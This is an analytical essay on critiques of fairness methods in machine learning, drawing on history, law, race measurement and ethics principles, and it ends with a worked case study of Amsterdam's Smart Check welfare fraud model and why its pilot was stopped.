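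They propose taking the traps in reverse order. A team would first ask whether a technical solution is appropriate at all. Only then would it ask whether the solution's effects are predictable, whether it can accommodate the relevant ideas of fairness, whether it suits the actual setting, and whether it includes the right people and data. For pre-trial detention, the team would compare a risk tool with judges' existing practice and with policies that make the tool unnecessary, such as releasing everyone charged with a non-violent crime, and would shelve the tool if it compared badly.

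Formal methods can accommodate some of this. In the lending model of Liu and colleagues, making no loans leaves a group's average score unchanged, so a policy that lowers the average is worse for the group than no lending. Ferrara includes methods that let a model abstain when it is too uncertain. But both begin with an institution that wants to sort people, and neither would lead a team to consider the release policy unless someone had already listed it as an option.

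Shelving a flawed risk tool is not neutral either, because the court goes back to relying on the judgments of probation officers and judges. Selbst and colleagues concede that these judgments are full of potential for bias, which is why people wanted risk tools in the first place. The comparison they recommend is therefore the right test, and it could favour the tool.

### Where to stop

Every model leaves something out, as does every sociological description. If leaving out the judge is an error, a critic can also object to leaving out the police who made the arrest, the housing policy that shaped the neighbourhood, and so on without end. Unless Selbst and colleagues offer a rule for where to stop, their objection applies to every model and tells a designer very little about any particular one.

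They anticipate part of this. They say that including everyone and everything would remove the benefits of abstraction, and they encourage researchers who cannot work with domain experts to at least state the limits of their results. But "at least one technical element and one social element" is a minimum, and it gives no guidance on which social element to choose or when a second or third would be worth the effort.

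Their own examples suggest a rule: include whatever could plausibly reverse the conclusion. In the pre-trial example, the gap in detention rates is 30% of the difference in how often judges follow the tool. A designer who wants to keep the gap below two percentage points therefore needs the judges' rates to differ by less than 6.7 points. She can publish that limit as a condition of her fairness claim, and the court can check it. Rates of 90% and 60% differ by 30 points, so the judges belong inside the boundary. If the rates had been 88% and 90%, she could have left the judges out.

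The rule works less well for things that nobody has measured or thought of, which is one reason to do fieldwork and pilot studies first. It also assumes that people agree on the conclusion at stake. Selbst and colleagues ask whether missing a court date is, in practice, a proxy for being poor. People who think it is may object to detaining anyone on that ground, even if groups are detained at equal rates.

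## The arguments from history and power, and the case against ethics principles

Someone who objects to jailing people for being poor may accept a risk tool's arithmetic but object to what the court does with the scores, and to the history that left some people poorer and more heavily policed than others. Several critics of fair ML start from objections like these. They argue that researchers could account for the judge, the appeals process and everything else that affects the outcome, and still only help an unjust institution run more smoothly.

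### Fairness measures before machine learning

The dispute over COMPAS had precedents. Weinberg (2022), in *Rethinking Fairness*, draws on Hutchinson and Mitchell's history of the arguments over educational and employment tests in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers responded to those arguments with mathematical definitions of fairness that compared subgroups of the population. They found that some definitions conflicted, and critics objected that numbers could not capture fairness. Over time, the researchers paid less attention to what society and the law needed from a definition and more to making it unambiguous.

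Ochigame, another historian Weinberg cites, describes how US insurers used such definitions. When civil rights and feminist activists objected to insurers setting prices by risk class, the industry answered with "actuarial fairness", the idea that a price is fair if it matches the risk, and presented it as a technical matter outside politics. The debate then shifted from whether insurers should sort people by risk to whether their predictions were accurate. In the 1970s, credit-scoring companies also appealed to statistical objectivity to stop legislation that would have banned their scores.

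The insurers' success shows that a company can use a technical definition to fend off regulation. But a technical measure can also embarrass a company, as ProPublica's false positive rates embarrassed Northpointe. The history is a reason to ask who chose a measure and why, but it doesn't show that measures in general protect the powerful.

### What fair ML inherits from anti-discrimination law

Anna Lauren Hoffmann, an information scholar at the University of Washington, makes the historical argument through law. Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, reasons roughly as follows:

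1. US courts have interpreted anti-discrimination law in ways that limit what it can do about inequality.
2. Fair ML researchers look for discrimination in much the same ways as the courts.
3. Fair ML will therefore have much the same limits unless its researchers change their approach.

The legal scholar Alan David Freeman argued in 1978 that the Supreme Court had reduced discrimination to the misconduct of identifiable people. Victims had to isolate the harm that a blameworthy person had caused, even if winning the case would not help them unless other conditions also changed. Hoffmann sees the same focus on finding a culprit in the search for a biased data set, a biased algorithm or a design team with blind spots. Many researchers accept that discrimination can be unintentional, but in her view they have only replaced "bad actors" with "bad data". Once an engineer has fixed the faulty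 part, the conditions that produced the data are left for others to address.

Courts also tended to consider one category at a time. Kimberlé Crenshaw, who introduced the term "intersectionality", found that Black women lost employment discrimination cases partly because courts compared them with Black men when the claim was about race and with white women when it was about gender. An invented employer with 100 applicants from each of four groups shows how an audit can repeat the mistake:

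| Hired | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| White applicants | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Total | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |

The employer satisfies statistical parity by race and by gender, yet hires Black women at a third of the rate for Black men or white women. Kearns and co-authors responded with a method that checks very large numbers of subgroups. Hoffmann calls it an improvement but denies that it is intersectional in Crenshaw's sense, because Crenshaw asked how institutions such as courts create and rank categories of people.

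Her point is also useful to auditors. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million, so most subgroups in a real data set will contain almost nobody. An auditor has to choose which subgroups to examine closely, and the history of who has lost out is a sensible guide.

Hoffmann's remaining parallel is that courts and fair ML researchers both concentrate on whether people are deprived of rights, opportunities and material resources. She argues that this leaves out the conditions that determine whether people can use those goods, such as whether a building has wheelchair access. She argues that it also leaves out harms to dignity, such as the degrading results that Safiya Noble found when she searched Google for "black girls".

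She also notes that equal error rates can have unequal consequences, because better-off people have more time and money to contest a decision. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of each group. If 60% of the wrongly flagged people in the richer group get the decision overturned, but only 20% in the poorer group do, the remaining errors affect 4% of the richer group and 8% of the poorer group. An auditor could measure this difference, but only by tracking the results of appeals as well as the model's flags.

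The analogy with law is persuasive within limits. Hoffmann supports it with well-chosen examples, all from the United States, but she doesn't count how many fairness papers fit the pattern. The analogy also doesn't show that fair ML is useless, since a law that covers only some discrimination still protects people from what it covers. Hoffmann does not claim otherwise, and says she is not offering "some fatal diagnosis".

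Some philosophers would object to her goal as well as her diagnosis. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a bank whose algorithm lends less often to members of an ethnic minority. The gap disappears among applicants with the same income, assets, education and credit history, but minority applicants have worse records because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. Some people would call the algorithm unbiased because it predicts repayment accurately, while others would call it biased because it adds to racial inequality in wealth. The paper argues against imposing the second, egalitarian view, which is a fair challenge to anyone who treats that view as obvious. However, a bank that keeps using the accurate algorithm is also acting on a contested view.

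### Race as an attribute and race as a process

Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, apply a similar argument to the "race" column in datasets. They hold that racial categories come from particular political and administrative histories, and that race consists of how institutions and people treat one another. Fair ML researchers nonetheless handle race as a fixed personal attribute with a few possible values. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the field's methods play down the structural causes of unfairness and make racial categories seem natural.

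US census history illustrates the first premise. Until 1960, census interviewers decided what race people were, and from then on people classified themselves. A 1977 federal directive set five standard groups, which spread to companies and schools. A 1997 revision made Hispanic an ethnicity instead of a race and let people choose more than one race. A person's category could therefore change between censuses even if nothing about her had changed.

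Hanna and colleagues borrow a scheme from the sociologist Wendy Roth, who separates several things that researchers record as "race":

| What is recorded | How researchers collect it | What it is suited to studying |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question about how a person identifies | Voting, social networks |
| Self-classification | Boxes on a census or other form | Population change, rates of disease |
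| Observed race | An interviewer's judgment | Discrimination, criminal justice |
| Reflected race | Asking what race most people think one is | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair and other features | Discrimination, health care |

These can disagree for the same person and can change. Hanna and colleagues cite research by Saperstein and Penner in which people who lost a job or went to prison became more likely to "darken" themselves in survey answers. Race in such data is therefore partly a result of the inequality that researchers use it to explain.

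The COMPAS data show how little attention the field had paid to how racial categories are assigned. The Broward County records classified defendants as Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Other. When Hanna and colleagues asked Jeff Larson of ProPublica how the county had assigned these categories, he did not know, and hundreds of publications had by then cited ProPublica's story.

Such uncertainty can alter a fairness measure. For example, a tool might flag 400 of the 1,000 people in one group who should not be flagged, and 200 of the 1,000 such people in a second group. If clerks record a random quarter of the first group as members of the second, the second group's measured false positive rate rises from 20% to 24%, because it now has 300 wrong flags among 1,250 people. The first group's rate stays at 40%, so the measured gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, and examining the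 tool alone could not reveal this.

Researchers can sometimes find a serious problem without data on people's race. Rashida Richardson and her co-authors studied 13 US jurisdictions with predictive policing systems. In nine of them, the systems had taken in data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. Hanna and colleagues give this as an example of studying racism instead of race.

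They still want researchers to record race, and to do it better. They reject a proposal by Benthall and Haynes to replace racial categories with "race-like" ones that an algorithm infers from patterns such as residential segregation, because people would keep treating each other according to the old categories. They advise researchers to choose the measure that fits the harm, explain the choice and collect several measures where possible. For facial analysis software, which responds to appearance, researchers had already begun to compare error rates by skin tone.

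This is the easiest of the historical arguments for an engineer to act on, since much of it concerns measurement. The charge that group fairness treats all groups as interchangeable is harder to answer. A formula that compares error rates gives the same result when the group labels are swapped, and it has no term for which group has faced past discrimination.

### Birhane's relational ethics

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane extends the argument about race to anything people find ambiguous. What counts as acceptable behaviour, ill health or a normal body is politically contested and changes over time. A computer system needs fixed categories, so someone has to settle these questions before it can run. Birhane objects that this political decision is then treated as technical sorting. *Competing narratives in AI ethics* (Watson, Mökander and Floridi, 2024) quotes her objection at length.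 She concludes that the resulting harms are not side effects that an engineer can remove by "debiasing" a data set.

*Five views on the foundations of data science* reports her view that the urge to fix bias comes from a real moral concern but assumes that there is one correct pattern to recover. The choice to look for bias, build an unbiased algorithm or model the data as they are reflects values, and data scientists should not make it alone. She instead proposes a relational ethics, which treats people and their problems as parts of a web of relationships, puts understanding before prediction and starts with the people a system is most likely to harm. A welfare office that followed it would talk to people it had wrongly investigated before deciding whether to have a model and what it should predict.

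Watson and colleagues answer that refusing to quantify is risky for anyone who hopes to change society through policy. The usual alternative to an algorithm is an expert's judgment or a bureaucratic rule, and both have their own biases. They cite Johnson and Zhang's work on housing vouchers and school funding, where officials rank people by broad priority categories that treat different degrees of need as the same. A predictive model might distinguish these degrees.

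This reply weakens the case against automation in particular, because officials were fitting people's ambiguous circumstances into boxes on a form long before they had computers. It has less force against the advice to start with the people most affected, which would improve a paper form too. But affected people can disagree. Claimants whom the office has wrongly investigated may want fewer checks, while others may want more if they think fraud endangers their benefits. A relational approach includes both groups in the discussion but doesn't determine whose view should prevail.

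### Fairness in an unjust world

Some researchers inside the field reached similar conclusions through political philosophy, which distinguishes ideal from non-ideal theory. An ideal theorist describes a just world and judges a policy by how far it closes the gap between that world and ours. Statistical parity follows this approach: lending rates might be equal in a just world, so the method makes them equal now. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) argues that closing such a gap can be a mistake if one ignores how it arose, who is responsible for correcting it and what the correction will do. One example is the lending simulation in which equal lending rates lowered a disadvantaged group's credit scores.

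They want researchers to consider who uses a model's predictions, in what context and for what purpose, and argue that this can reveal better remedies than adjusting the algorithm. Researchers can thus use the critics' history as evidence about which remedy will work, without giving up formal methods. Sahlgren (2024) has since outlined six non-ideal approaches to fair ML.

Ben Green, another critic with a technical background, takes this further in a proposal he calls substantive fairness. He and Lily Hu had argued that using even accurate, calibrated predictions of reoffending punishes Black defendants for having lived in conditions that lead to crime. He recommends asking first what social inequality lies behind a disparity, then which reforms would reduce that inequality or make the decision less harmful, and only then whether an algorithm could help with those reforms.

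Under the proposal, the fairness measures would still conflict, as the impossibility theorem shows, but the conflict would do defendants much less harm. In the simple sentencing policy that Chouldechova analysed, a difference of 12 months between the maximum and minimum penalties meant about 2.6 extra months, on average, for Black defendants who would not reoffend. If the legislature cut the difference to 3 months, the extra penalty would fall to about 0.7 months without any change to the scores. Making that cut is a political decision, which a developer asked only to improve the tool cannot make.

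### Ethics principles

Critics of corporate and government ethics frameworks argue that the frameworks are narrow in the same way as error rates and have less effect. Companies and governments could claim that the frameworks cover the values that error rates leave out. In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Daniel Greene, Hoffmann and Luke Stark examined prominent statements of values for AI from companies and civil groups. They found that the statements adopted some of the critics' language but fitted it into a limited view of ethics, in which AI is inevitable and experts should ensure that engineers design it well. This view leaves little room for asking whether to build a system at all.

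The media scholar Luke Munn put the case more bluntly in a 2022 paper on the "uselessness" of AI ethics, which he discussed in an interview, *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics* (Hendrix, 2022). He argues that principles such as fairness, privacy and benefit to humanity are too vague to guide developers, and that nobody enforces them. Computing courses treat ethics as an optional extra, and the industry that hires their graduates has a poor ethical record. Developers therefore carry on as before. Vagueness also helps companies, which can define each term to suit what they already do.

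Munn points to more than 80 sets of principles, including one from the Vatican. Their number is evidence of their popularity but can't establish that they have no effect. Testing that would require comparing projects that used principles with projects that did not, or at least asking the people who were supposed to apply them, as researchers have done in interviews at companies. His claim that the principles are vague is easier to accept because it can be checked by reading them.

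Munn is also less dismissive of principles than his title suggests. In the interview he calls them "good as a starting point" and explains how to make one usable. A professional body could specify that, for its engineers, transparency means showing users how a system reaches its decisions, rather than publishing all the data or the company's accounts. Someone would then have to be accountable when a system fell short, because seeing a fault does not give anyone the power to correct it. Munn prefers local standards to universal ones and mentions tests that Māori communities use to decide whether a technical intervention is legitimate.

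Critics often accuse companies of "ethics washing", or using ethics boards and principles to look responsible and avoid regulation. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti argues that some of these critics have slipped into "ethics bashing", dismissing ethics altogether because companies have misused the word. Moral philosophy is a way of examining reasons, and a principle on a company's website is at most one product of it. Her point applies to every argument in this dispute, because anyone who calls an ethics board a sham, or a search result degrading, is making a moral judgment and will need reasons to defend it.

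### Refusing a system

If a system's purpose is wrong, making it fairer may be the wrong response. Seven of the 25 human-science texts reviewed in *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) propose "ethical refusal" on the ground that some technologies, such as surveillance systems, cannot be made fair. Hanna and colleagues quote the writer J. Khadijah Abdurahman, who wants researchers to reject the caging of human beings, not only contest how an algorithm defines protected groups.

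Two separate arguments support refusal. The first is that some treatment is wrong even when an institution distributes it evenly, so comparing groups statistically cannot detect the wrong. The second is that repairing a bad system can do harm by making it more useful and easier to defend. Weinberg reports that researchers have used photographs of immigrants, abused children and dead people to make facial recognition work more equally across groups, and that officials then use the "fairer" technology to justify more surveillance. Critics call this "predatory inclusion". In related work on data ethics, Hoffmann argues that talk of inclusion scatters opposition to structural inequality.

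A hypothetical example shows when fixing a system could increase the harm it does. Suppose a face-matching system wrongly identifies 10 in every 1,000 people from a minority, and the police scan 10,000 of them a year, producing 100 false matches. Engineers then cut the error rate to 1 in 1,000, the same as for everyone else. If the police keep scanning 10,000 people from the minority a year, false matches will fall to 10, but if they now feel able to scan 200,000, false matches will rise to 200. The argument therefore depends on whether better accuracy leads to wider use, a factual question whose answer varies between systems.

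Watson and colleagues reject opposition to AI "on principle" and, like Selbst and colleagues, want to compare each system with the alternatives. They add that abandoning an algorithm may return the decision to the same biased institutions that critics blame for its data. This is a strong objection to refusing a tool for loans or bail, since someone will make those decisions anyway. It is a weaker objection to refusing a system that lets the state do something new. Before facial recognition, no official identified every face in a crowd, so a city that refuses to use it in its streets does not hand the task back to a biased official.

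### The charge of dogmatism

Watson and colleagues place these disputes between two narratives. They use "sociotechnical dogmatism" for the enthusiasts' view that better technology will solve social problems. "Sociotechnical skepticism", which they associate with critical data studies, consistently emphasises harm. They criticise strong sceptics much as they criticise the enthusiasts, saying that these sceptics oppose technology by reflex and demand results that are impossible or cannot be measured. They describe both narratives as ideal types that few people hold in full.

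Their main tool is the Pareto frontier, the set of available models whose error cannot be reduced without increasing their unfairness, and vice versa. Watson and colleagues quote the computer scientists Kearns and Roth, who say that any model on the frontier implies a numerical weighting of error against unfairness, whether or not its designer admits it. A critic who asks for a model better than all of these is asking for one that does not exist.

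The point is correct for a court that has already decided to predict reoffending from its existing data and keep its current penalties. But those decisions determine which models are available and how much harm an error does. Green's reforms and the better records that Hanna and colleagues want would change the options, so neither proposal is a request for the impossible.

Watson and colleagues also take Hoffmann to argue that the logic of computation itself is unfit for problems of social injustice. She makes the milder claim that the problems she discusses have no easy fix in code or data, and she asks for sustained attention to the kind of world that computational systems help to build. Watson and colleagues accept that critical data studies has an important role in bringing problems to light. They have a better case against critics who deny that facts can be assembled at all, because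 those critics could not then say that any policy had made things worse.

### What reviews of the literature found

Much of this depends on what fair ML researchers actually leave out, which Weinberg's survey can't settle. She collected 58 sources from 2015 to 2021 and sorted their criticisms into nine themes, including the definition of fairness, racial classification, ethics washing and the neglect of long-term effects. She included only works that presented themselves as critiques of computational fairness methods, so her survey is a good guide to the objections but doesn't estimate how often they are justified.

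Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, examined the fairness papers directly. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", took 75 relevant results and kept 30 that had appeared in AI venues. They then asked whether each paper dealt with six tenets of intersectionality, using three or four questions for each. One answer, even an implicit one, was enough for a paper to count:

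| Tenet | What the reviewers looked for | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Attention to many groups and competing needs | 97% |
| Social inequality | How inequalities arise and persist | 83% |
| Social justice | A commitment to act on them | 83% |
| Relationality | Links between categories, technical choices and people affected | 60% |
| Social context | The time and place of the work | 57% |
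| Social power | Who makes the choices and whom they affect | 53% |

When Ovalle and colleagues required answers to at least three questions, the share of papers that counted as addressing relationality fell from 60% to 7%, or about two papers. They found that most researchers had reduced intersectionality to comparing a fairness measure across subgroups such as Black women. One team created its "intersectional" variable by joining the ethnicity and marital status columns. Another mentioned "interlocking systems of power and oppression" in its abstract and did not discuss power again.

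A passing mention of power was enough to count, yet almost half the papers had none, which makes the results more damaging. The sample was also favourable to the field, since it came from a search for the word "intersectionality" and 22 of the 30 papers cited critical scholarship on it. Of those 22, 64% dealt with power, compared with 25% of the rest, which is only two papers out of eight. The tenets leave room for judgment, and while three people assessed 11 of the papers, as few as one assessed each of the other 19. Even so, the review is decent evidence that researchers who adopt the term often drop the analysis of power that came with it. Ovalle and colleagues still consider subgroup measures useful as a starting point for questions about structure.

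Valença and de Souza Santos compared 45 literature reviews on fairness from software engineering with 25 texts from human sciences such as law, sociology and communication. All 45 reviews defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes results, and 19 also treated it as a formal property of the system. Of the 25 human sciences texts, 23 described fairness as a social and political idea shaped by history and power, and 20 criticised AI practitioners for failing to deal with social complexity.

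The contrast arises partly because the researchers selected human-science texts that critiqued engineers' methods. They also set reviews of other people's work beside individual arguments. Their example of what fairness measures miss is the death of several Uber drivers in Rio de Janeiro after navigation software sent them into areas controlled by militias. Comparing outcomes between groups would not have revealed the danger, although an ordinary safety test might have. Steering drivers away from those areas, however, would leave residents without the service.

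The engineering reviews mention context more often than any other challenge, and several concede that statistical methods do not address the root causes of discrimination. Their recommendations, however, are mostly technical. By the classification of Valença and de Souza Santos, 39 of the 45 cover techniques that adjust the algorithm or model, 13 cover human involvement in the system, and two cover asking at the outset what fairness should require of the system.

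## A welfare model built to be fair: Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The department asked at the outset what fairness should require, and it followed most of the advice in the fair ML literature and in ethics frameworks. It chose a fairness measure and gave reasons for the choice, tested for bias, corrected the bias it found and consulted benefit recipients. It stopped the project after trying the model on real applicants.

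Amsterdam had reason to be careful. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents claiming childcare benefits. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Rotterdam had been scoring welfare recipients for fraud risk since 2018. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* describes how Rotterdam investigated thousands of high scorers and ended the benefits of hundreds.

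In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue from critical data studies that the bias in Rotterdam's algorithm came from ideas about undeserving migrant mothers that had long been part of Dutch welfare policy. In their view, anyone who had read the model's variables, such as enrolment in a language course, against that history could have seen the problem before the launch. Amsterdam's designers took a similar precaution by leaving such variables out.

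### The aim and the model

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and can send suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, gave the Pulitzer Center's reporters figures showing that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to replace the caseworker's first screening, so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of investigations would find a problem. An internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people spared from debt collection.

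The designers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature of an application, so that staff can see what pushed a score up. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

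The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The labels were caseworkers' judgments, which the city admitted were open to interpretation. The people in the records were also unrepresentative of beneficiaries, because someone had already thought them worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports' account of its audit, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, puts the share labelled "investigation worthy" in the training data at more than 50%, whereas the caseworkers' ordinary screening flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population.

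### Choosing a fairness measure

The city decided to equalise the false positive share, the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by the size of the whole group. Officials reasoned that an unnecessary investigation harms the person investigated, and that no group should carry more of this burden than another. They rejected the false discovery rate as too concerned with the efficiency of the model's predictions. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because staff only have to check flagged applications and don't need to know how many of the unflagged ones were in order.

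Lighthouse Reports published results for the first version of the model, split by whether applicants were Dutch. These results can be used to calculate each group's base rate, the share that warrants investigation. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of a group that does not warrant investigation. For Dutch applicants that is 13.70 / 25.86 = 0.530, so the base rate is 47.0%. For non-Dutch applicants it is 17.68 / 43.88 = 0.403, so the base rate is 59.7%.

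| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch, by a factor of 1.53 |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch, 1.70 |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch, 1.29 |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch, 1.19 |
| Base rate (derived) | 47.0% | 59.7% | |
| Warranted cases caught (derived) | 44.4% | 59.2% | |

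The model was biased against Dutch applicants if judged only by its false discovery rate. By the other three measures, it was biased against non-Dutch applicants, and the gap ranged from 29% on the measure the city chose to 70%.

As a result, even if engineers had met the target exactly by bringing the non-Dutch false positive share down to 13.70%, the non-Dutch false positive rate at these base rates would have been 13.70 / 40.3, or 34%, against 26% for Dutch applicants. The city did not mention in its reasons that a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong in her file would still have been about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as a Dutch applicant in the same position.

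These base rates come from caseworkers' decisions, so if caseworkers judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, the true gap in wrong flags would be wider than the table shows.

### The first test and the caseworkers' own record

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

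Officials also took the unusual step of measuring the caseworkers' errors at this stage. The caseworkers had the opposite bias to the model and were more likely to investigate women and Dutch nationals without cause. This is not what one would expect if a model trained on human decisions simply copied the humans' bias. The two comparisons involve different things, however, because a model trained on the outcomes of investigations learns who was found to have a problem once under suspicion, while the caseworkers' errors depend on whom they chose to suspect.

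### Reweighting

The team knew the project would end if it could not reduce the bias, so it reweighted the training data by nationality and label. It gave cases labelled as worth investigating more weight if the person had a Western nationality and less if not, and did the reverse for the other cases. It then retrained the model and repeated the bias tests.

The derived base rates indicate the rough size of the adjustment, although they compare Dutch with non-Dutch applicants, while the city compared Western with non-Western nationalities. If half of all cases in the data were worthy, the usual formula would give a worthy case a weight of 0.50 / 0.47 = 1.06 in the Dutch group and 0.50 / 0.597 = 0.84 in the non-Dutch group. Unworthy cases would get weights of 0.94 and 1.24 respectively.

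Training penalizes errors more on records with larger weights. The original model was not given anyone's nationality, but it could learn that, say, a certain pattern of addresses went with a worthy label partly because that pattern also went with being foreign. Reweighting weakens the part of this link that comes from nationality. The team needed nationality only to train the model, not to score applicants.

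The new model did well on the city's chosen measure of fairness, with almost equal false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at spotting applications that deserved a closer look. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, said, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, which the team had not tried to correct. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates had grown substantially, as had the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had missed the gap for parents because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of this kind of problem in a letter. He wrote that a model corrected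 for migration background might still treat migrant women unfairly, and that if the city fixed that, the model might still be unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes.

### Must a gain on one measure cost another?

Lighthouse Reports compares the search for fairness to whack-a-mole and says it is mathematically guaranteed that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another". But the impossibility result only rules out eliminating bias by all the definitions at once when base rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect. It is still possible to reduce bias by all of them.

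The first model's own figures provide a counterexample. Imagine a better model that makes half as many errors of each kind in each group, with the base rates unchanged:

| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | First model | Half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 15.6 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.0 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
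| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 1.1 points |

Every gap narrows. Even a worse model can avoid the trade-off. If the city had cancelled one in ten flags on non-Dutch applicants at random, the first three gaps would have shrunk and the false discovery rates would have stayed where they were. (The model would have caught fewer real cases, and a rule that depends on nationality would probably not survive a court.)

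So the trade-off that Lighthouse Reports observed in Amsterdam was real but not inevitable. Reweighting changes how much each old record counts but adds no new information about applicants, so a team that relies on it will often improve one kind of equality and worsen another. Better features or more reliable labels might have improved several kinds at once.

### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August 2023. The project page on openresearch.amsterdam, a website for the city's research, dates it from April to August. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), a law article that draws on the city's final evaluation, gives the same dates, and the Algorithm Register announced an April start. The pilot therefore more likely started in April than in June.

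Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26%. A staff member then reviewed each flagged application using a six-question checklist, which asked, for instance, whether the model's three most important data points clearly indicated a problem. The checklist was meant to stop staff from trusting the score too readily. The application went to an enforcement specialist only after this review. Applicants could refuse to have their data scored, but none did.

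According to the Pulitzer Center story, a person reviewed the same applications in parallel, but Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old screening, and Çapkurt's diagram of the process shows the same. Unflagged applications went straight to an income adviser. So the city had no caseworkers' decisions on the same applications to compare with the model's, and it would have learned of a missed case only if the adviser noticed it.

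Lighthouse Reports judged the pilot's results more harshly than the city did. Its analysis found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations, which were barely more likely than before to find a problem. According to openresearch.amsterdam's summary of the city's evaluation, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The two sides may disagree partly because they counted different things. If the city counted only cases that remained after the checklist, unnecessary investigations could have fallen even though the model was flagging too many people. Neither side could settle the matter because the pilot had no parallel group of applications for comparison.

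Lighthouse Reports and the city also differ about bias. Lighthouse Reports found that the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the result in the first test. The city called its own bias analysis inconclusive.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The council endorsed the decision the following April. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to the fall of 2024. This is probably a mistake for 2023, because it also places the end less than a year after the reporting began. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

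### Why the model failed in use

The model flagged too many applications because half the cases in its training data were worth investigating, and its scores reflected that rate. Suppose the true rate among ordinary applicants is 7%, the share that caseworkers used to flag. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27, in the training data, where the starting odds were 1 to 1. Among ordinary applicants, the starting odds are 0.07 to 0.93, or 0.075. Multiplying 1.27 by 0.075 gives odds of 0.096, so an application that just crosses the threshold has about a 9% chance of being worth investigating, not 56%. To flag only applications with a real chance of at least 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

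In the pilot, Smart Check flagged 26% of the applications it scored, which fits this account. The first model would have flagged 27% of people in a group with a base rate of 7% if its error rates for Dutch applicants had held there. The match is rough, because the city had retrained the model by then and nobody knows the true base rate. But Lighthouse Reports also blames a threshold that was too low and says the city could easily have raised it. This part of the failure was an ordinary calibration error that statisticians know how to fix.

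The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but the team never reweighted by gender, and that gap reversed too. The change in base rates doesn't explain the reversal either. Suppose a model met the city's target in data like the first model's, with false positive rates of 26% for Dutch and 34% for non-Dutch applicants. In a population where 7% of each group is worthy of investigation, its false positive shares would be 24% and 32%. Non-Dutch applicants would be worse off, whereas in the pilot Dutch applicants were.

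Some of the reversal may also have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,582 applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong. A 22% difference would then mean roughly 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. In groups of this size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 people, so a difference of 20 would not be unusual. On these assumptions, the city was right to call the result inconclusive, and a longer pilot could have given it more evidence.

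History helped critics predict only some of these results. Van Schie and colleagues would have expected the first model's bias against people with a migration background and the heavier burden on parents. But neither their account nor the builders' tests gave anyone reason to expect a model that wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others.

### The case that the purpose was wrong

The Participation Council, a city advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives, had opposed Smart Check since 2021. In March 2022 it asked the city to end the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It objected to age as a risk factor, to the use of personal data and to the lack of democratic control. It also argued that the approach was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

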